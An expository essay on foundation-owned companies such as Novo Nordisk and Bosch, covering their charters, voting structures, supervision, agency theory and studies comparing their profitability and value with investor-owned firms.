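# Foundation-owned companies such as Novo Nordisk and Bosch as evidence on control without owners

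## How a foundation comes to own a company, and who then controls it

An industrial foundation, which lawyers also call an enterprise foundation, is a foundation that controls a business company. Usually the company's founder or founding family gave it the controlling shares, and the gift was final. The foundation votes the shares and collects the dividends, and nobody owns the foundation. A foundation-owned company is one in which such a foundation, or an equivalent trust, holds the controlling votes. Examples are Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, and Bosch, the German engineering group. Thomsen (2026), in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform*, adds Rolex, Ikea, the Tata group in India and Hershey in the United States.

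Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, wrote that review of the research for the 150th anniversary of the Carlsberg Foundation, one of the oldest foundations of this kind. He estimates, very roughly, that the world has 2,500 industrial foundations and 4,300 foundation-owned companies, not counting subsidiaries. On that estimate, they make up 0.8 percent of the world's foundations and 0.002 percent of its companies. In Denmark, however, foundation-owned companies account for more than 6 percent of employment, more than 12 percent of value added, more than 30 percent of business research and development, and more than half of the stock market's value. Denmark has over 1,300 registered industrial foundations, but only 400 to 500 own companies, and about 100 large ones account for more than 95 percent of the group's economic activity.

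Much of what is known about these foundations comes from Thomsen and a small circle of colleagues, and industrial foundations have funded part of the work. Thomsen's *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations* (2012) acknowledges support from the Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Lundbeck foundations, among others. Thomsen also co-wrote, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation helped fund, the European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a draft statute with a long comparison of national rules. The favourable conclusions about performance call for more caution than the legal descriptions, which readers can check against the statutes.

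### The gift and the charter

A founder who wants the company to continue after their death, but trusts neither heirs nor future shareholders to ensure this, can give the shares to a foundation, a permanent holder with written instructions. As Thomsen points out, burning the share certificates would not help, because the founder's stake would pass to the other shareholders or go to managers and employees as higher pay.

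The European Law Institute defines a foundation by five features. It has its own legal personality, its assets are irrevocably separate from the founder's, it has no owners, members or shareholders, the founder has fixed its purpose, and a board acts for that purpose. The Danish statute, *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (Retsinformation, consolidated March 2025), has nearly the same definition. It also requires a purpose that the foundation can pursue for many years, typically at least ten according to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024).

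The gift is more final in some countries than in others. In Austria, a founder may later revoke the foundation or change its purpose if they reserved the right to do so at the start. A German founder may keep the power to appoint the whole board. Danish law is stricter. The founder cannot take the gift back, and the founder and close relatives may form a majority of the board only with the supervisory authority's consent.

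Few founders do this, because they have to give away most of their fortune and, as Thomsen remarks, their children may be disappointed. High taxes on private wealth and inheritance once made the choice easier in Denmark and Sweden, since the money would often have gone to tax otherwise. Danish founders choose the form far less now that those taxes are lower, though many of the large foundations are older than the taxes. The United States tax code discourages the form with a 200 percent penalty on foundations' business holdings above 20 percent. Foundation-owned companies are therefore not a random sample of all companies, which complicates any comparison with investor-owned firms.

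A foundation's charter contains the founder's instructions, fixes its purpose and binds its board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association*, adopted in their present form in September 2024, list four purposes. The board must provide a stable basis for the business and research of Novo Nordisk, of its sister company Novonesis (which makes enzymes and other biological products) and of other companies in which the foundation's holding company has a material stake. It must also support medical research, diabetes hospital research in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social purposes. The board must be unanimous to change these purposes or dissolve the foundation.

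Under the Danish act, every change to a charter, even a unanimous one, needs the authority's permission, and a change of purpose also needs the consent of a second agency, Civilstyrelsen, regardless of the charter's own rules on amendments. The authority can also change a clause on its own initiative if nobody can carry the clause out or it has become clearly unsuitable, but it must first negotiate with the board and get Civilstyrelsen's consent.

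Nobody can take over a foundation by acquiring most of its voting shares, as they could with a company, because a foundation has no shares. Its board may be free to sell the foundation's assets, but the proceeds stay in the foundation and must serve its purpose. If the Novo Nordisk Foundation dissolved, its assets could go only to the purposes set out in its charter.

The nondistribution constraint bars a nonprofit from paying its surplus to the people who control it. Under Danish law, a foundation's founders, board members, executives and auditors may receive only customary pay for their work. The same limit applies to their spouses, partners and minor children. Loans to any of these people are also unlawful, apart from ordinary business dealings. The authority can cut a board's fees if it finds them too high.

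### Who chooses the board

Because foundations have no shareholders to elect a board, most have a self-perpetuating one, whose members choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ* on governance describes a board of ten. Employees of the group elect three members, and the board elects the other seven for one-year terms by a two-thirds vote. A committee of board members nominates those seven, without the employee representatives taking part. Re-election is possible up to the age of 75, though the foundation's guidelines set twelve years as the normal limit. The foundation says that the chair answers to the board, and that the Danish Business Authority monitors whether the board follows the law and the charter.

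The European Law Institute concedes that this raises a problem of accountability. It defends the arrangement by arguing that outsiders with a right to appoint members could capture the foundation for their own ends. That is plausible, but it is an argument against only one remedy and does not solve the accountability problem.

Danish law does at least block the most obvious way for a company's managers to gain control of the foundation that owns it. Managers may not appoint members of the foundation's board, so a chief executive cannot pick the people who are supposed to judge him or her. An executive of the company also may not chair the foundation's board without special consent.

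### Two ways of separating votes from capital

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that managed assets of DKK 694 billion at the end of 2025. Novo Holdings holds 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3 percent of the votes, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Two classes of share produce the gap. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page gives a nominal share capital of DKK 446.5 million, of which A shares make up 107.5 million and B shares 339.0 million. An A share carries ten votes and a B share of the same nominal value carries one. The A shares, all of them in the hands of Novo Holdings, therefore have

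10 × 107.5 / (10 × 107.5 + 339.0) ≈ 76 percent of the votes

on 24 percent of the capital. Novo Holdings also has B shares worth about 4 percent of the capital, and these bring the totals to 28.1 and 77.3. At ten votes to one, a holder of all the A shares would need only a little more than one eleventh of the capital for a majority. The foundation has set itself a much higher floor, 25.5 percent, as it explains on the page Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*.

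Under the charter, Novo Holdings may not sell its A shares. The foundation can give up control only in connection with a capital increase, a merger or something similar, and only if the board thinks this is necessary to keep the business internationally competitive and the authority consents.

Bosch has a different arrangement. Robert Bosch, who started the firm in Stuttgart in 1886 and died in 1942, outlined three possible ownership structures in his will, and according to the campaign site stewards.gr his executors chose the present one. Bosch (2026) states that Robert Bosch Stiftung GmbH holds 94 percent of the share capital. Although *Stiftung* is German for foundation, this body is legally a limited company with a charitable purpose. It receives dividends and makes grants, but it has transferred its votes to a separate trust company, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, which has about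 93 percent of the votes, according to Bosch. The family kept a 0.001 percent share that carries about 7 percent of the votes when it passed the rest of its stake to two nonprofit bodies, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020).

| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Novo Nordisk** | | |
| Novo Holdings, for the foundation | 28.1% | 77.3% |
| All other shareholders | 71.9% | 22.7% |
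| **Bosch** | | |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung | about 94% | none |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | practically none | about 93% |
| Bosch family and its company | about 5% | about 7% |
| Bosch itself | about 1% | none |

The stated reason for the split at Bosch is to keep charity and business apart. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that a charitable institution does not engage in corporate activity. Bosch describes the trust company's job as "safeguarding the company's long-term existence and in particular its financial independence".

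Both companies are under ownerless control, meaning control by a body that has no owners and whose members have no personal claim on the profits. Bosch is the purer case of control without a financial interest. Novo Nordisk has plenty of residual claimants, people with a right to whatever is left after all other claims on the firm are met. They hold almost three quarters of the capital and cannot outvote the foundation, but they can sell, and the share price reflects their views. The foundation also needs the profit for its own work. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* ties the level of its grants to the results of Novo Holdings. At Bosch, the body that holds the votes has almost no claim on the dividends, which fund a separate body that has no vote.

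### Charity, family and the stock exchange

Foundations also differ in purpose. A charitable foundation supports research, culture or people in need, and may hold its company mainly as a source of income. Other foundations have the company's survival as a purpose in itself. Thomsen reports that foundations usually combine the two, often with the business first, as in the Novo Nordisk charter. A family foundation exists to support the founder's descendants. France, Spain and Portugal do not accept this purpose, while Denmark allows a family priority in receiving grants only for relatives alive at the founding and one generation not yet born. Thomsen treats pure family foundations as close to ordinary family business. They provide little evidence about control without owners, because the family has an obvious interest in watching the board.

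The other division is between listed and unlisted companies. Novo Nordisk's B shares trade in Copenhagen and New York, while Bosch has no listed shares. Where a foundation owns the whole company, the same people may sit on both boards, with no outside shareholder to object. Listed companies have to publish more and have a share price, so researchers know most about the foundation-owned companies that already face the most outside scrutiny.

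### Who can still intervene

The supervisory authority has the widest formal powers. In Denmark it can order a board to comply with the law and the charter, appoint investigators at the foundation's expense, remove a member who has proved unfit or unworthy, and fill a seat that the board has not filled as the charter requires. A board needs the authority's consent for any extraordinary step that might endanger the charter or the foundation's existence. The auditor must report serious breaches directly to the authority.

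Public supervisors check whether foundations follow the law. Thomsen writes that a foundation office will replace a board that grossly overpays itself but will almost never be able to challenge a bad business decision. The European Law Institute finds that the Danish authority has particularly extensive powers but uses them sparingly, while Austria and many German states supervise private foundations only lightly. In the Netherlands, the supervisor is a court. In a few other countries, only courts can remove board members, and in Denmark a court dissolves a foundation at the authority's request.

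Minority shareholders have some limited rights. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* statement for 2025, amending the company's articles requires two thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented at the meeting. Novo Holdings cannot meet the capital requirement alone if the other shareholders take part. But most other resolutions need only a simple majority of votes, and the general meeting elects the board. The foundation's stated policy is to nominate two directors and otherwise support a majority of independent ones. It departed from that policy in November 2025, as the voting rules allow.

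Lenders have no vote, but they can refuse credit or attach conditions to it, and a foundation-owned company that cannot pay them goes bankrupt like any other. They seem to demand less of foundation-owned companies, however. Thomsen cites work by Buchanan and Kaya finding that listed ones get loans with fewer conditions and lower demands for collateral. That may well reflect sound finances, but it also means lenders provide less outside oversight of the board.

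### What to measure

None of these parties can replace a lawful but mediocre board or sell the company to someone who will, as shareholders elsewhere can. If such boards perform badly, the effects should appear in the accounts, and researchers have mostly looked at four figures. Return on assets is a year's profit divided by total assets. Tobin's q is a company's market value, including debt, divided by the total assets in its accounts, so it requires a share price. The equity ratio is the share of a company's assets financed by its owners' money and retained profit rather than by debt. The payout ratio is the share of profit that a company pays to its shareholders as dividends.

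These figures are easier to compute than to interpret. A high equity ratio and a low payout may mean that a board is protecting its own comfort and security, but they may equally mean that it is obeying a charter in which the founder asked for survival and independence. Self-serving drift is a gradual shift of resources away from an organisation's purpose and towards its own growth, security or insiders. When a foundation's purpose includes the company's security, such drift and obedience to the charter can look much alike from outside. People have begun to ask about the same drift in organisations run by AI systems, which would also have no owner's stake in the result. Foundation-owned companies offer decades of records on whether people who control a large company for generations, own none of it and choose their own successors continue to serve the purpose they were given or come to serve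 themselves.

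## What economic theory predicts for a company without owners

Standard economic theory predicts that the people who run a company without owners will come to serve themselves, or at least grow slack. The prediction is based on agency costs, the losses that arise when those who run an organisation pursue their own ends instead of its purpose. Every large company has some, because its managers own little of it, but most of the known remedies depend on shareholders, and a foundation has none. A smaller body of theory holds that having no owners can be an advantage, because nobody then gains much by cheating customers, employees or lenders.

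### The case for failure

Most later authors start from Fama and Jensen (1983). *Separation of Ownership and Control* argues that a company tends to produce cheaply if it is run for its residual claimants, who gain when it cuts costs. Fama and Jensen expect the surviving form of organisation to be the one that delivers a product at the lowest price while covering its costs.

In a small business the manager and the residual claimant are usually the same person, so there is little need for monitoring. But because this person has most of their fortune in one firm, they will value a risky project less than investors with money in many firms would, and may turn down projects that would have lowered costs. Large listed companies spread the risk over many shareholders, but someone then has to monitor the managers. Fama and Jensen argue that such companies do this by having managers propose and carry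 out decisions while a board approves them and checks the results.

A foundation seems to have the disadvantages of both arrangements. Its board members have no claim on the profit, unlike the small owner, and it often has most of its wealth in a single company, unlike the shareholders of a listed one. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, interpret Fama and Jensen this way and add that a foundation-owned company cannot attract outside equity.

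The arguments about risk and capital are weaker than the one about incentives. In Fama and Jensen's account, owners are cautious because their own money is at risk, but a foundation's directors have none at stake. If the directors are cautious, the reason must lie in the charter or in their reputations. Foundation-owned companies can sometimes raise outside equity, as Novo Nordisk has, but they may find it hard to raise more. Thomsen (2018) writes in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* that institutional investors have for decades refused to buy into new issues with two classes of share.

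In an ordinary listed company, a takeover is the shareholders' last resort if the board fails too. When bad management depresses the share price, an outsider can buy control cheaply, replace the managers and profit as the price recovers. Fama and Jensen credit this point to the legal scholar Henry Manne, who wrote about the market for corporate control in 1965. The threat of a takeover also gives managers a reason to run the company well before anyone bids, but a foundation with a majority of the votes removes that threat.

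Charities, like foundation-owned companies, face no threat of takeover. Fama and Jensen argue that donors would have little assurance their money was safe if a charity's board consisted of insiders and experts chosen by those insiders. Charities therefore tend to have boards of substantial donors who serve without pay and approve their own successors. On this account, a self-perpetuating board is a safeguard because managers cannot choose the people who oversee them, but it depends on board members who keep giving their own money or time. An industrial foundation is funded by dividends and typically had one big donor, who in the older cases is long dead. Its board is also self-perpetuating, but it lacks the continuing donors who make a charity's board trustworthy.

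Jensen argued in 1986 that unchecked managers spend surplus cash on buying other companies, even at a price that destroys value, because size brings power and paying out the surplus would leave them less to run. As Schröder and Thomsen summarise his argument, the danger is greatest in mature companies with steady cash flows and weak governance, which can easily have more cash than good projects to spend it on. Ordinary shareholders who want the dividend will object. In a foundation-owned company, however, the largest dividend may go to a foundation whose board members cannot keep any of it, and the researchers or patients who would have received the grants have no vote.

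Taken together, these arguments imply that foundation-owned companies should not survive, and *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* describes them as firms that "according to simplistic agency theory, should not be viable". Yet thousands exist, and the Carlsberg Foundation has controlled its brewery for well over a century. Fama and Jensen assume that costly forms of organisation die out, so the survival of these companies is awkward for their argument. It does not refute the argument, because a rich company with a strong brand can waste money for a very long time if nobody can sell it.

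### Customers who cannot check what they are buying

In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why nonprofits sell services with a theory he called contract failure, which Hwang and Lund (2025) recount in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. One of his examples is the nursing home. Many patients are too frail to judge their care or complain about it, and an insurer who never sees the home often pays the bill. An owner could cut the care and keep the savings. A nonprofit home cannot pay its savings out to anyone, so families have more reason to trust it. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits may be worse at keeping costs down, and thought the extra trust made up for this only in some trades.

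Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the idea into a model in which even a selfish founder may choose to run a nonprofit. Customers pay in advance for a service whose quality no court can verify. The founder then chooses the quality *q*, which costs *c*(*q*) to produce. Each unit of missing quality also costs the founder an amount *b* in guilt or lost reputation. A for-profit founder keeps the surplus as cash. A nonprofit founder can take it only as perquisites, such as better offices, free meals or shorter days, and each unit of money spent on these is worth only a fraction *d* of a unit of cash. The two founders raise quality until

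for-profit: *c*′(*q*) = *b*  nonprofit: *d* × *c*′(*q*) = *b*

where *c*′(*q*) is the cost of a little more quality. Because *d* is below one and extra quality gets steadily more expensive, the nonprofit founder goes further.

As an invented example, suppose that full quality is 6 and that quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to produce. Customers pay 30 for full quality and 5 less for each point they expect to be missing. For each missing point, the founder feels guilt equivalent to losing 4 in cash. The founder values perquisites at 80 percent of the cash spent on them. Once customers have paid, a for-profit founder could raise quality from 4 to 5 by spending another 4.5, but this would avoid only 4 in guilt, so the founder stops at quality 4. A nonprofit founder would otherwise spend that 4.5 on perquisites worth only 3.6, so this founder raises quality to 5. Customers foresee both choices, so they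 pay the for-profit 20 and the nonprofit 25.

| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4 | 5 |
| Price | 20 | 25 |
| Cost of production | 8 | 12.5 |
| Surplus | 12 | 12.5 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 12 | 10 |
| Guilt or lost reputation | 8 | 4 |
| Founder's net gain | 4 | 6 |

The nonprofit founder ends up better off because customers pay more to a seller who gains little by cutting quality. A for-profit founder would do better still, with a net gain of 8.5, by promising quality 5, charging 25 and keeping the promise. But customers would not believe the promise, because once they had paid, the founder could gain another half unit by dropping back to quality 4.

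The result depends on the numbers. If customers took only 2 off the price for each missing point of quality, the for-profit founder would be better off, with 10 against the nonprofit founder's 8.4. The for-profit founder would also be better off, with 34 against 30, if full quality sold for 60, because the nonprofit founder would have to spend so much money on perquisites. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. If perquisites were as good as cash, both founders would choose quality 4, and nonprofit status would not reassure customers.

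The model also requires that the founder cannot later convert the firm and take the surplus. The irrevocable gift to a foundation meets that condition well, but the theory otherwise fits industrial foundations badly. Novo Nordisk has been extremely profitable. Buyers can judge Carlsberg's beer without much trouble, and the same is true of the car parts sold by Mahle, which a foundation owns almost entirely. Hwang and Lund point out that Hansmann did not expect to find nonprofits in the drug industry either, because each purchase is small and customers can easily switch. They also quote Hansmann and Thomsen's later concession that the typical products of Danish foundation-owned companies involve no unusual gap in knowledge between company and customer. The limit on distributing profits is also looser than in a nonprofit nursing home, since it binds the foundation, while the company it owns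 may have other shareholders who take profits out.

Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that reputation and competition can have the same effect. Luxury carmakers, for example, protect their reputations without being nonprofits. Hansmann and Thomsen offer an alternative explanation, that founders want to control their companies after they die. That motive is believable, but it does not explain why the companies would do well.

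### Promises to employees and lenders

Trust may matter more to a foundation-owned company's employees than to its customers. Employees who spend years learning skills that only one employer needs are exposed, because the employer can then hold down their pay or dismiss them. Glaeser and Shleifer apply their model to this case too, and Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) develop the point for foundations in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*. A company may gain from an unwritten promise of steady employment, but only if employees believe it will keep that promise when layoffs would raise profits. A foundation's promise is more believable than most owners', because the foundation expects to still own the company in thirty years and has no residual claimants demanding dividends.

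The same patience affects investment. Thomsen and colleagues cite surveys in which American managers discounted future income at about twice their companies' cost of capital. If capital costs 8 percent a year, 100 received in ten years is worth about 46 today, so a project that produces it for 35 is worth doing. Managers who discount at 16 percent value the same 100 at about 23 and turn the project down. Fear of a takeover can make this worse, since managers may raise this year's profit by cutting investments that outsiders cannot see. The lack of a takeover threat therefore has a benefit as well as a drawback.

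A board can also be too patient. With a discount rate of 4 percent, it would value the same 100 at about 68 and might spend 60 on it. Thomsen and colleagues regard such excessive long-termism as a contradiction in terms, because it endangers the company's survival. That conclusion seems hasty, because a company with large reserves and no impatient owner can overinvest for decades before its survival is in doubt.

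Shareholders can gain from a gamble whose losses fall partly on lenders, and they can limit their own risk by holding shares in many companies. A foundation that wants one company to survive has less interest in such gambles, which gives lenders a reason to prefer it as an owner. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) sets out the hypothesis that foundation control eases this conflict between shareholders and lenders and so lowers credit risk. But a company that is safe for its lenders is not necessarily well run, because a board that avoided every risk would also please them.

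The commitment to employees is similarly ambiguous. According to *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany*, the lack of owners strengthens other interested parties, especially employees. Staff may be loyal because the company treats them fairly, or comfortable because nobody has the power to ask them for more work.

### Directors who identify with the purpose

The arguments so far assume that people respond mainly to money. Identity economics studies how people's sense of who they are affects their choices. Thomsen uses it to suggest that profit incentives matter less if directors identify with the foundation's aims. Even directors with more ordinary motives would generally prefer the foundation to own a successful company, since success brings prestige and more money to give away. They also have a legal duty to the foundation. Thomsen thinks social pressure may help too, which may be why the form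 is common in northern Europe, where trust is high and corruption is low. High taxes there also make money a weaker reward. How the boards are set up may also matter, particularly managerial distance, which is Hansmann and Thomsen's measure of how separately a foundation and its company are governed.

Hwang and Lund go further and argue that a purpose can replace monitoring by shareholders, because it gives managers a direction, motivates staff, and gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Their example is Patagonia, the American clothing company, which has expanded its repair and second-hand business knowing that this would reduce sales of its new clothes. They argue that people believe in the purpose because they can see the company giving up profit for it. They do not claim that nonprofits are generally more efficient than other companies.

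How far a purpose constrains a board surely depends on what the purpose is. "Save our home planet" at least rules some things out. A charter that asks for the company's survival and independence gives a board far less to judge its decisions against. Directors who identify strongly with a company may believe that the founder wanted more reserves, more subsidiaries and an undisturbed management. Their devotion would then gradually lead them to serve their own interests without acting in bad faith.

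### Turning the two views into predictions

Thomsen concludes that theory gives no clear prediction about how foundation-owned companies perform overall. Schröder and Thomsen derive four hypotheses from the agency view, which they chose because most finance scholars hold it. Foundation-owned companies should have lower profitability and market value than comparable firms. Companies owned by charitable foundations should do worse than those owned by family foundations, whose beneficiaries have a reason to monitor them. Unlisted foundation-owned companies should do worse than listed ones, which outside investors scrutinise. Finally, foundation-owned companies' shares should earn lower abnormal returns when the companies announce acquisitions. An abnormal return is a share's return around an announcement minus the return expected from the market.

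If the trust and commitment arguments are right, a company without owners should be about as profitable as other firms, or more profitable where quality is hard to judge. The arguments can hold even if its profitability is no higher. In the worked case, the nonprofit's surplus was slightly larger, but its margin was 50 percent of the price, compared with 60 percent for the for-profit firm, and the founder then spent the surplus on perquisites. Equal profitability would therefore be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that ownership makes little difference or that slack and trust both have large effects that cancel out.

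Idle cash and low payouts also fit both views. Managers who face no demand for dividends will keep the money, but so will a board that wants to keep its promises to staff and lenders in a recession. Slow growth may come from managers avoiding effort or from a refusal to dilute the foundation's votes. Both views also predict that boards will seldom replace managers. The two views' predictions should differ under strain, when a committed board will spend its reserves to keep its promises and dismiss a chief executive who keeps failing.

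Glaeser and Shleifer expect nonprofits to offer better wages, benefits and working conditions, so generous pay and conditions for staff are consistent with either view. High cash pay for the people in control is harder to reconcile with their theory, because those people's promise to customers works only if they cannot turn the surplus into something nearly as good as cash.

| Area | Would count as self-serving drift | Fits both views |
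|---|---|---|
| Profitability | Falls steadily behind similar firms, with no gain in quality or service to the purpose | Somewhat lower margins |
| Idle cash | Keeps growing and stays unspent in bad years | Large reserves |
| Payout | Falls while cash piles up and grants shrink | Low payout |
| Growth | Repeated overpayment for acquisitions | Slow growth |
| Managers | Keep their jobs through years of poor results | Infrequent replacement |
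| Insiders' pay | Directors and executives earn well above the level at similar firms | Good pay and conditions for staff |

The middle column mostly describes changes over time or behaviour under pressure, because a company that was slack from the start has agency costs but has not drifted. How to interpret the findings in the right column depends largely on the charter. For example, a low payout needs more explaining if the founder wanted the money to go to medical research.

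## Profitability and company value compared with investor-owned firms

Most comparisons find that foundation-owned companies earn about as much on their assets as other companies. Danish and international studies tend to find that they do as well or better, while German studies find that they do slightly worse, and many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. These results are evidence against the prediction that a company without owners must fall behind. They are weaker evidence that foundation control does a company no harm, because founders choose which companies to give to foundations.

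Nearly all the studies compare the accounts of foundation-owned companies with those of other companies, and estimate how much the two groups differ after allowing for factors such as size, industry and year. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, usually less than one time in 20. If a difference is not significant, there may be no real difference, or the sample may have been too small to detect one, and most of these samples contain few foundation-owned companies.

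### Denmark and Sweden

In an early comparison, published in 1996, Thomsen studied a sample from the 300 largest non-financial companies in Denmark between 1982 and 1992. The foundation-owned companies did not differ significantly from investor-owned and family-owned ones in return on assets, return on equity (yearly profit divided by the owners' money in the firm) or sales growth. They made more profit on each krone of sales but had fewer sales for each krone of assets. Return on assets is the product of these two figures, so the differences roughly offset each other. This pattern would fit companies whose products command a high price, but also companies that own more buildings and machinery than they need.

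In a 1999 follow-up, Thomsen examined why foundation-owned companies did so well. He rejected monopoly profits, tax advantages, and monitoring by lenders or minority shareholders as explanations. He also found that the companies did relatively worse as they got older, the pattern that self-serving drift would produce.

Thomsen and Rose (2004), in a paper subtitled *Do Companies Need Owners?*, compared share returns for 171 companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange throughout 1996–1999. Foundations held a majority of the votes in 20 of them. Shares in these 20 earned returns similar to those of the other companies, with or without an adjustment for risk. Thomsen and Rose point out that an efficient market would produce similar returns anyway, because the starting share price would already reflect any known weakness.

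Return on assets was 2.2 to 5.9 percentage points higher in the foundation-owned companies, depending on the control variables, in a sample that averaged 4.9 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant at the usual level, but with 20 foundation-owned companies, the study could hardly have distinguished a large advantage or a moderate disadvantage from chance. The estimates for Tobin's q were also positive but even less stable, ranging from 0.5 to 5.7 when the average company had a q of 1.45. Some versions of the analysis also adjusted for the ratio of book value to market value. That ratio is roughly the inverse of Tobin's q, so adjusting for it removes part of the difference being measured.

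Matching the control group was not a very demanding test either. Thomsen and Rose acknowledge that takeovers were rare in Denmark, so the other companies had little to fear from them, and that controlling families may have diverted some of their companies' profits to themselves. They reply that earlier research had not shown that a lack of takeovers made northern European companies perform worse. Even so, companies whose shareholders can replace the board would have been a harder test than Danish family firms.

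A 2011 Swedish study by Dzansi, which Thomsen reviews, measured how much companies' market value grew relative to the capital they invested. The 26 listed companies in which foundations held more than 20 percent did better than companies with many small shareholders, and about as well as those with another dominant shareholder, such as a family or an institution. The benefit may therefore come from having a large, stable shareholder of any kind.

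Børsting and colleagues (2014) covered all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, including small, unlisted ones that earlier research had missed. According to Thomsen's summary of their results, foundation-owned companies had a lower return on assets overall than other companies. However, large foundation-owned companies did better than other large companies, while small ones did worse than other small companies. Because the large ones do most of the business, foundation-owned companies did better than other companies in averages weighted by size.

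Both averages can be right. Suppose nine small companies have assets of 1 each and earn a 4 percent return, while one large company has assets of 91 and earns 12 percent. The average return is 4.8 percent if each company counts equally, but 11.3 percent if companies are weighted by assets. The weighted average matters more for the Danish economy. The unweighted average is better for judging whether control without owners generally works, because each company is a separate trial and Novo Nordisk should count no more than a small, mediocre firm.

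Børsting and colleagues also found that foundation-owned companies produced more from a given amount of labour and capital, although their productivity grew no faster than other companies'. High productivity with low profits suggests that someone other than the shareholders receives part of the gain. Employees are the most likely recipients, since Thomsen describes Danish foundation-owned companies as paying well and dismissing people less often.

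### Germany

The German results are less favourable. Herrmann and Franke found in 2002 that foundation-owned firms were somewhat more profitable than others, but according to Thomsen the difference disappeared once they added control variables. Draheim and Franke later matched foundation-owned firms with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned firms had a lower return on assets, though the difference was typically not significant, and a significantly lower return on equity.

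German foundation-owned firms borrow less than similar firms, which explains part of the gap in return on equity. Their return would be lower even if they ran their businesses equally well. Suppose two firms each have assets of 100, earn 8 before interest and pay 4 percent interest on their debt. The first, with 30 in equity and 70 in debt, pays 2.8 in interest and keeps 5.2, a return on equity of 17 percent. The second, with 60 in equity and 40 in debt, pays 1.6 and keeps 6.4, a return of 11 percent.

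Staffing may explain some of the remaining difference. Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned firms used more labour than family firms, with similar wages and hiring and firing policies, and had slightly weaker financial performance. According to a later German study, the published version, *Employee Orientation and Financial Performance of Foundation Owned Firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2018), describes some foundation-owned firms as overstaffed and attributes this to their strong concern for employees and managers.

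That looks like the slack that agency theory predicts, but it may instead reflect more in-house production. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* reports that these firms substitute labour for materials, not for capital. A firm that makes its own parts needs more staff than one that buys them, even if its employees work just as hard.

Draheim and Heiler (2017), in *Foundation Owned Firms*, found that among the most profitable German firms, foundation-owned ones had a clearly lower return on assets than the others, but among the least profitable there was no gap. They attribute part of the gap among the most profitable firms to foundation-owned firms taking less risk. If so, foundation control in Germany lowers profitability partly because firms miss out on big successes. General slack should have lowered returns among the weaker firms too.

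Block, Jarchow and colleagues reported the overstaffing in *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* (2020). They identified 372 foundation-owned firms but could get accounts for only 136, covering 2006 to 2016, because many smaller firms do not have to publish theirs. If small foundation-owned firms do worse in Germany, as they do in Denmark, the published accounts overstate the performance of German foundation-owned firms as a whole.

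Block and colleagues compared foundation-owned firms only with one another, so their figures cannot show whether such firms do better or worse than investor-owned ones. Return on assets averaged 6.4 percent and was 3 percentage points higher in firms owned by family foundations than in those owned by charitable foundations. This casts some doubt on the favourable view of control without owners, because charitable foundations are the purer case of it. But Block and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether charitable foundations weaken their firms or whether owners of weaker firms are more likely to choose a charitable foundation.

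### Norway's savings banks

Some of the most favourable figures come from Norwegian savings banks, which traditionally had no shareholders. Bøhren and Josefsen (2013), whose results Thomsen reports, compared them with other banks from 1985 to 2002. The ownerless banks had an average return on assets of 0.88 percent, against 0.32 percent for commercial banks with shareholders and 0.42 percent for nonprofit banks that had sold securities to investors. Banks have low returns on assets because they hold very large loan books.

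The ownerless banks did significantly better during the Norwegian banking crisis of 1988 to 1992 because they had been more cautious. The result may not generalise to periods without a banking crisis, since a crisis favours careful banks and the same caution might have reduced their profits in a long boom.

These banks also differ from industrial foundations in who chooses the board. Depositors and other interested parties elected a board of representatives, which elected the directors. Because the banks had no owners but still held elections, their success is better evidence for doing without shareholders than for letting directors choose their own successors.

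### The international comparison

Schröder and Thomsen, in their July 2025 paper, have the widest sample. They began with 237 listed companies worldwide whose controlling owners are foundations. They excluded companies whose foundations have links to government, as well as financial companies and utilities, whose regulators may affect their results. They also required the foundation to be the largest owner, with at least 20 percent of the votes. Gaps in the data reduced the sample further, to 97 foundation-owned companies. Schröder and Thomsen matched these with family-owned and investor-owned companies in the same industry with similar total assets, for a total of 296 companies. The accounts run from 2001 to 2020 and supply 4,466 firm-years (one company's figures for one year), of which 1,358 belong to foundation-owned companies.

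Before any adjustment, the foundation-owned companies earned 12.1 percent on their assets and the others 10.0 percent. Their average Tobin's q was 1.63, against 1.32 for the others. They were also older, at 68 years on average against 51. To allow for such differences, Schröder and Thomsen estimated this equation:

*Performance*ᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁ × *Foundation*ᵢ + γ × *Controls*ᵢₜ + *Industry* + *Year* + εᵢₜ

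- *Performance*ᵢₜ is the return on assets, or Tobin's q, of company *i* in year *t*.
- β₀ is a common starting level.
- *Foundation*ᵢ equals 1 if a foundation controls the company and 0 if not. β₁ is therefore the gap between a foundation-owned company and an otherwise similar one, and it is the number that the study is after.
- *Controls*ᵢₜ stands for the company's size, debt, fixed assets relative to sales, intangible assets, age and sales growth. It also includes the growth of national income per head and whether the country has a common-law legal system, as Britain and the United States do. γ stands for the estimated effect of each.
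- *Industry* and *Year* give every industry and every year its own level, so that an industry's usual profitability or a worldwide recession does not distort the gap.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

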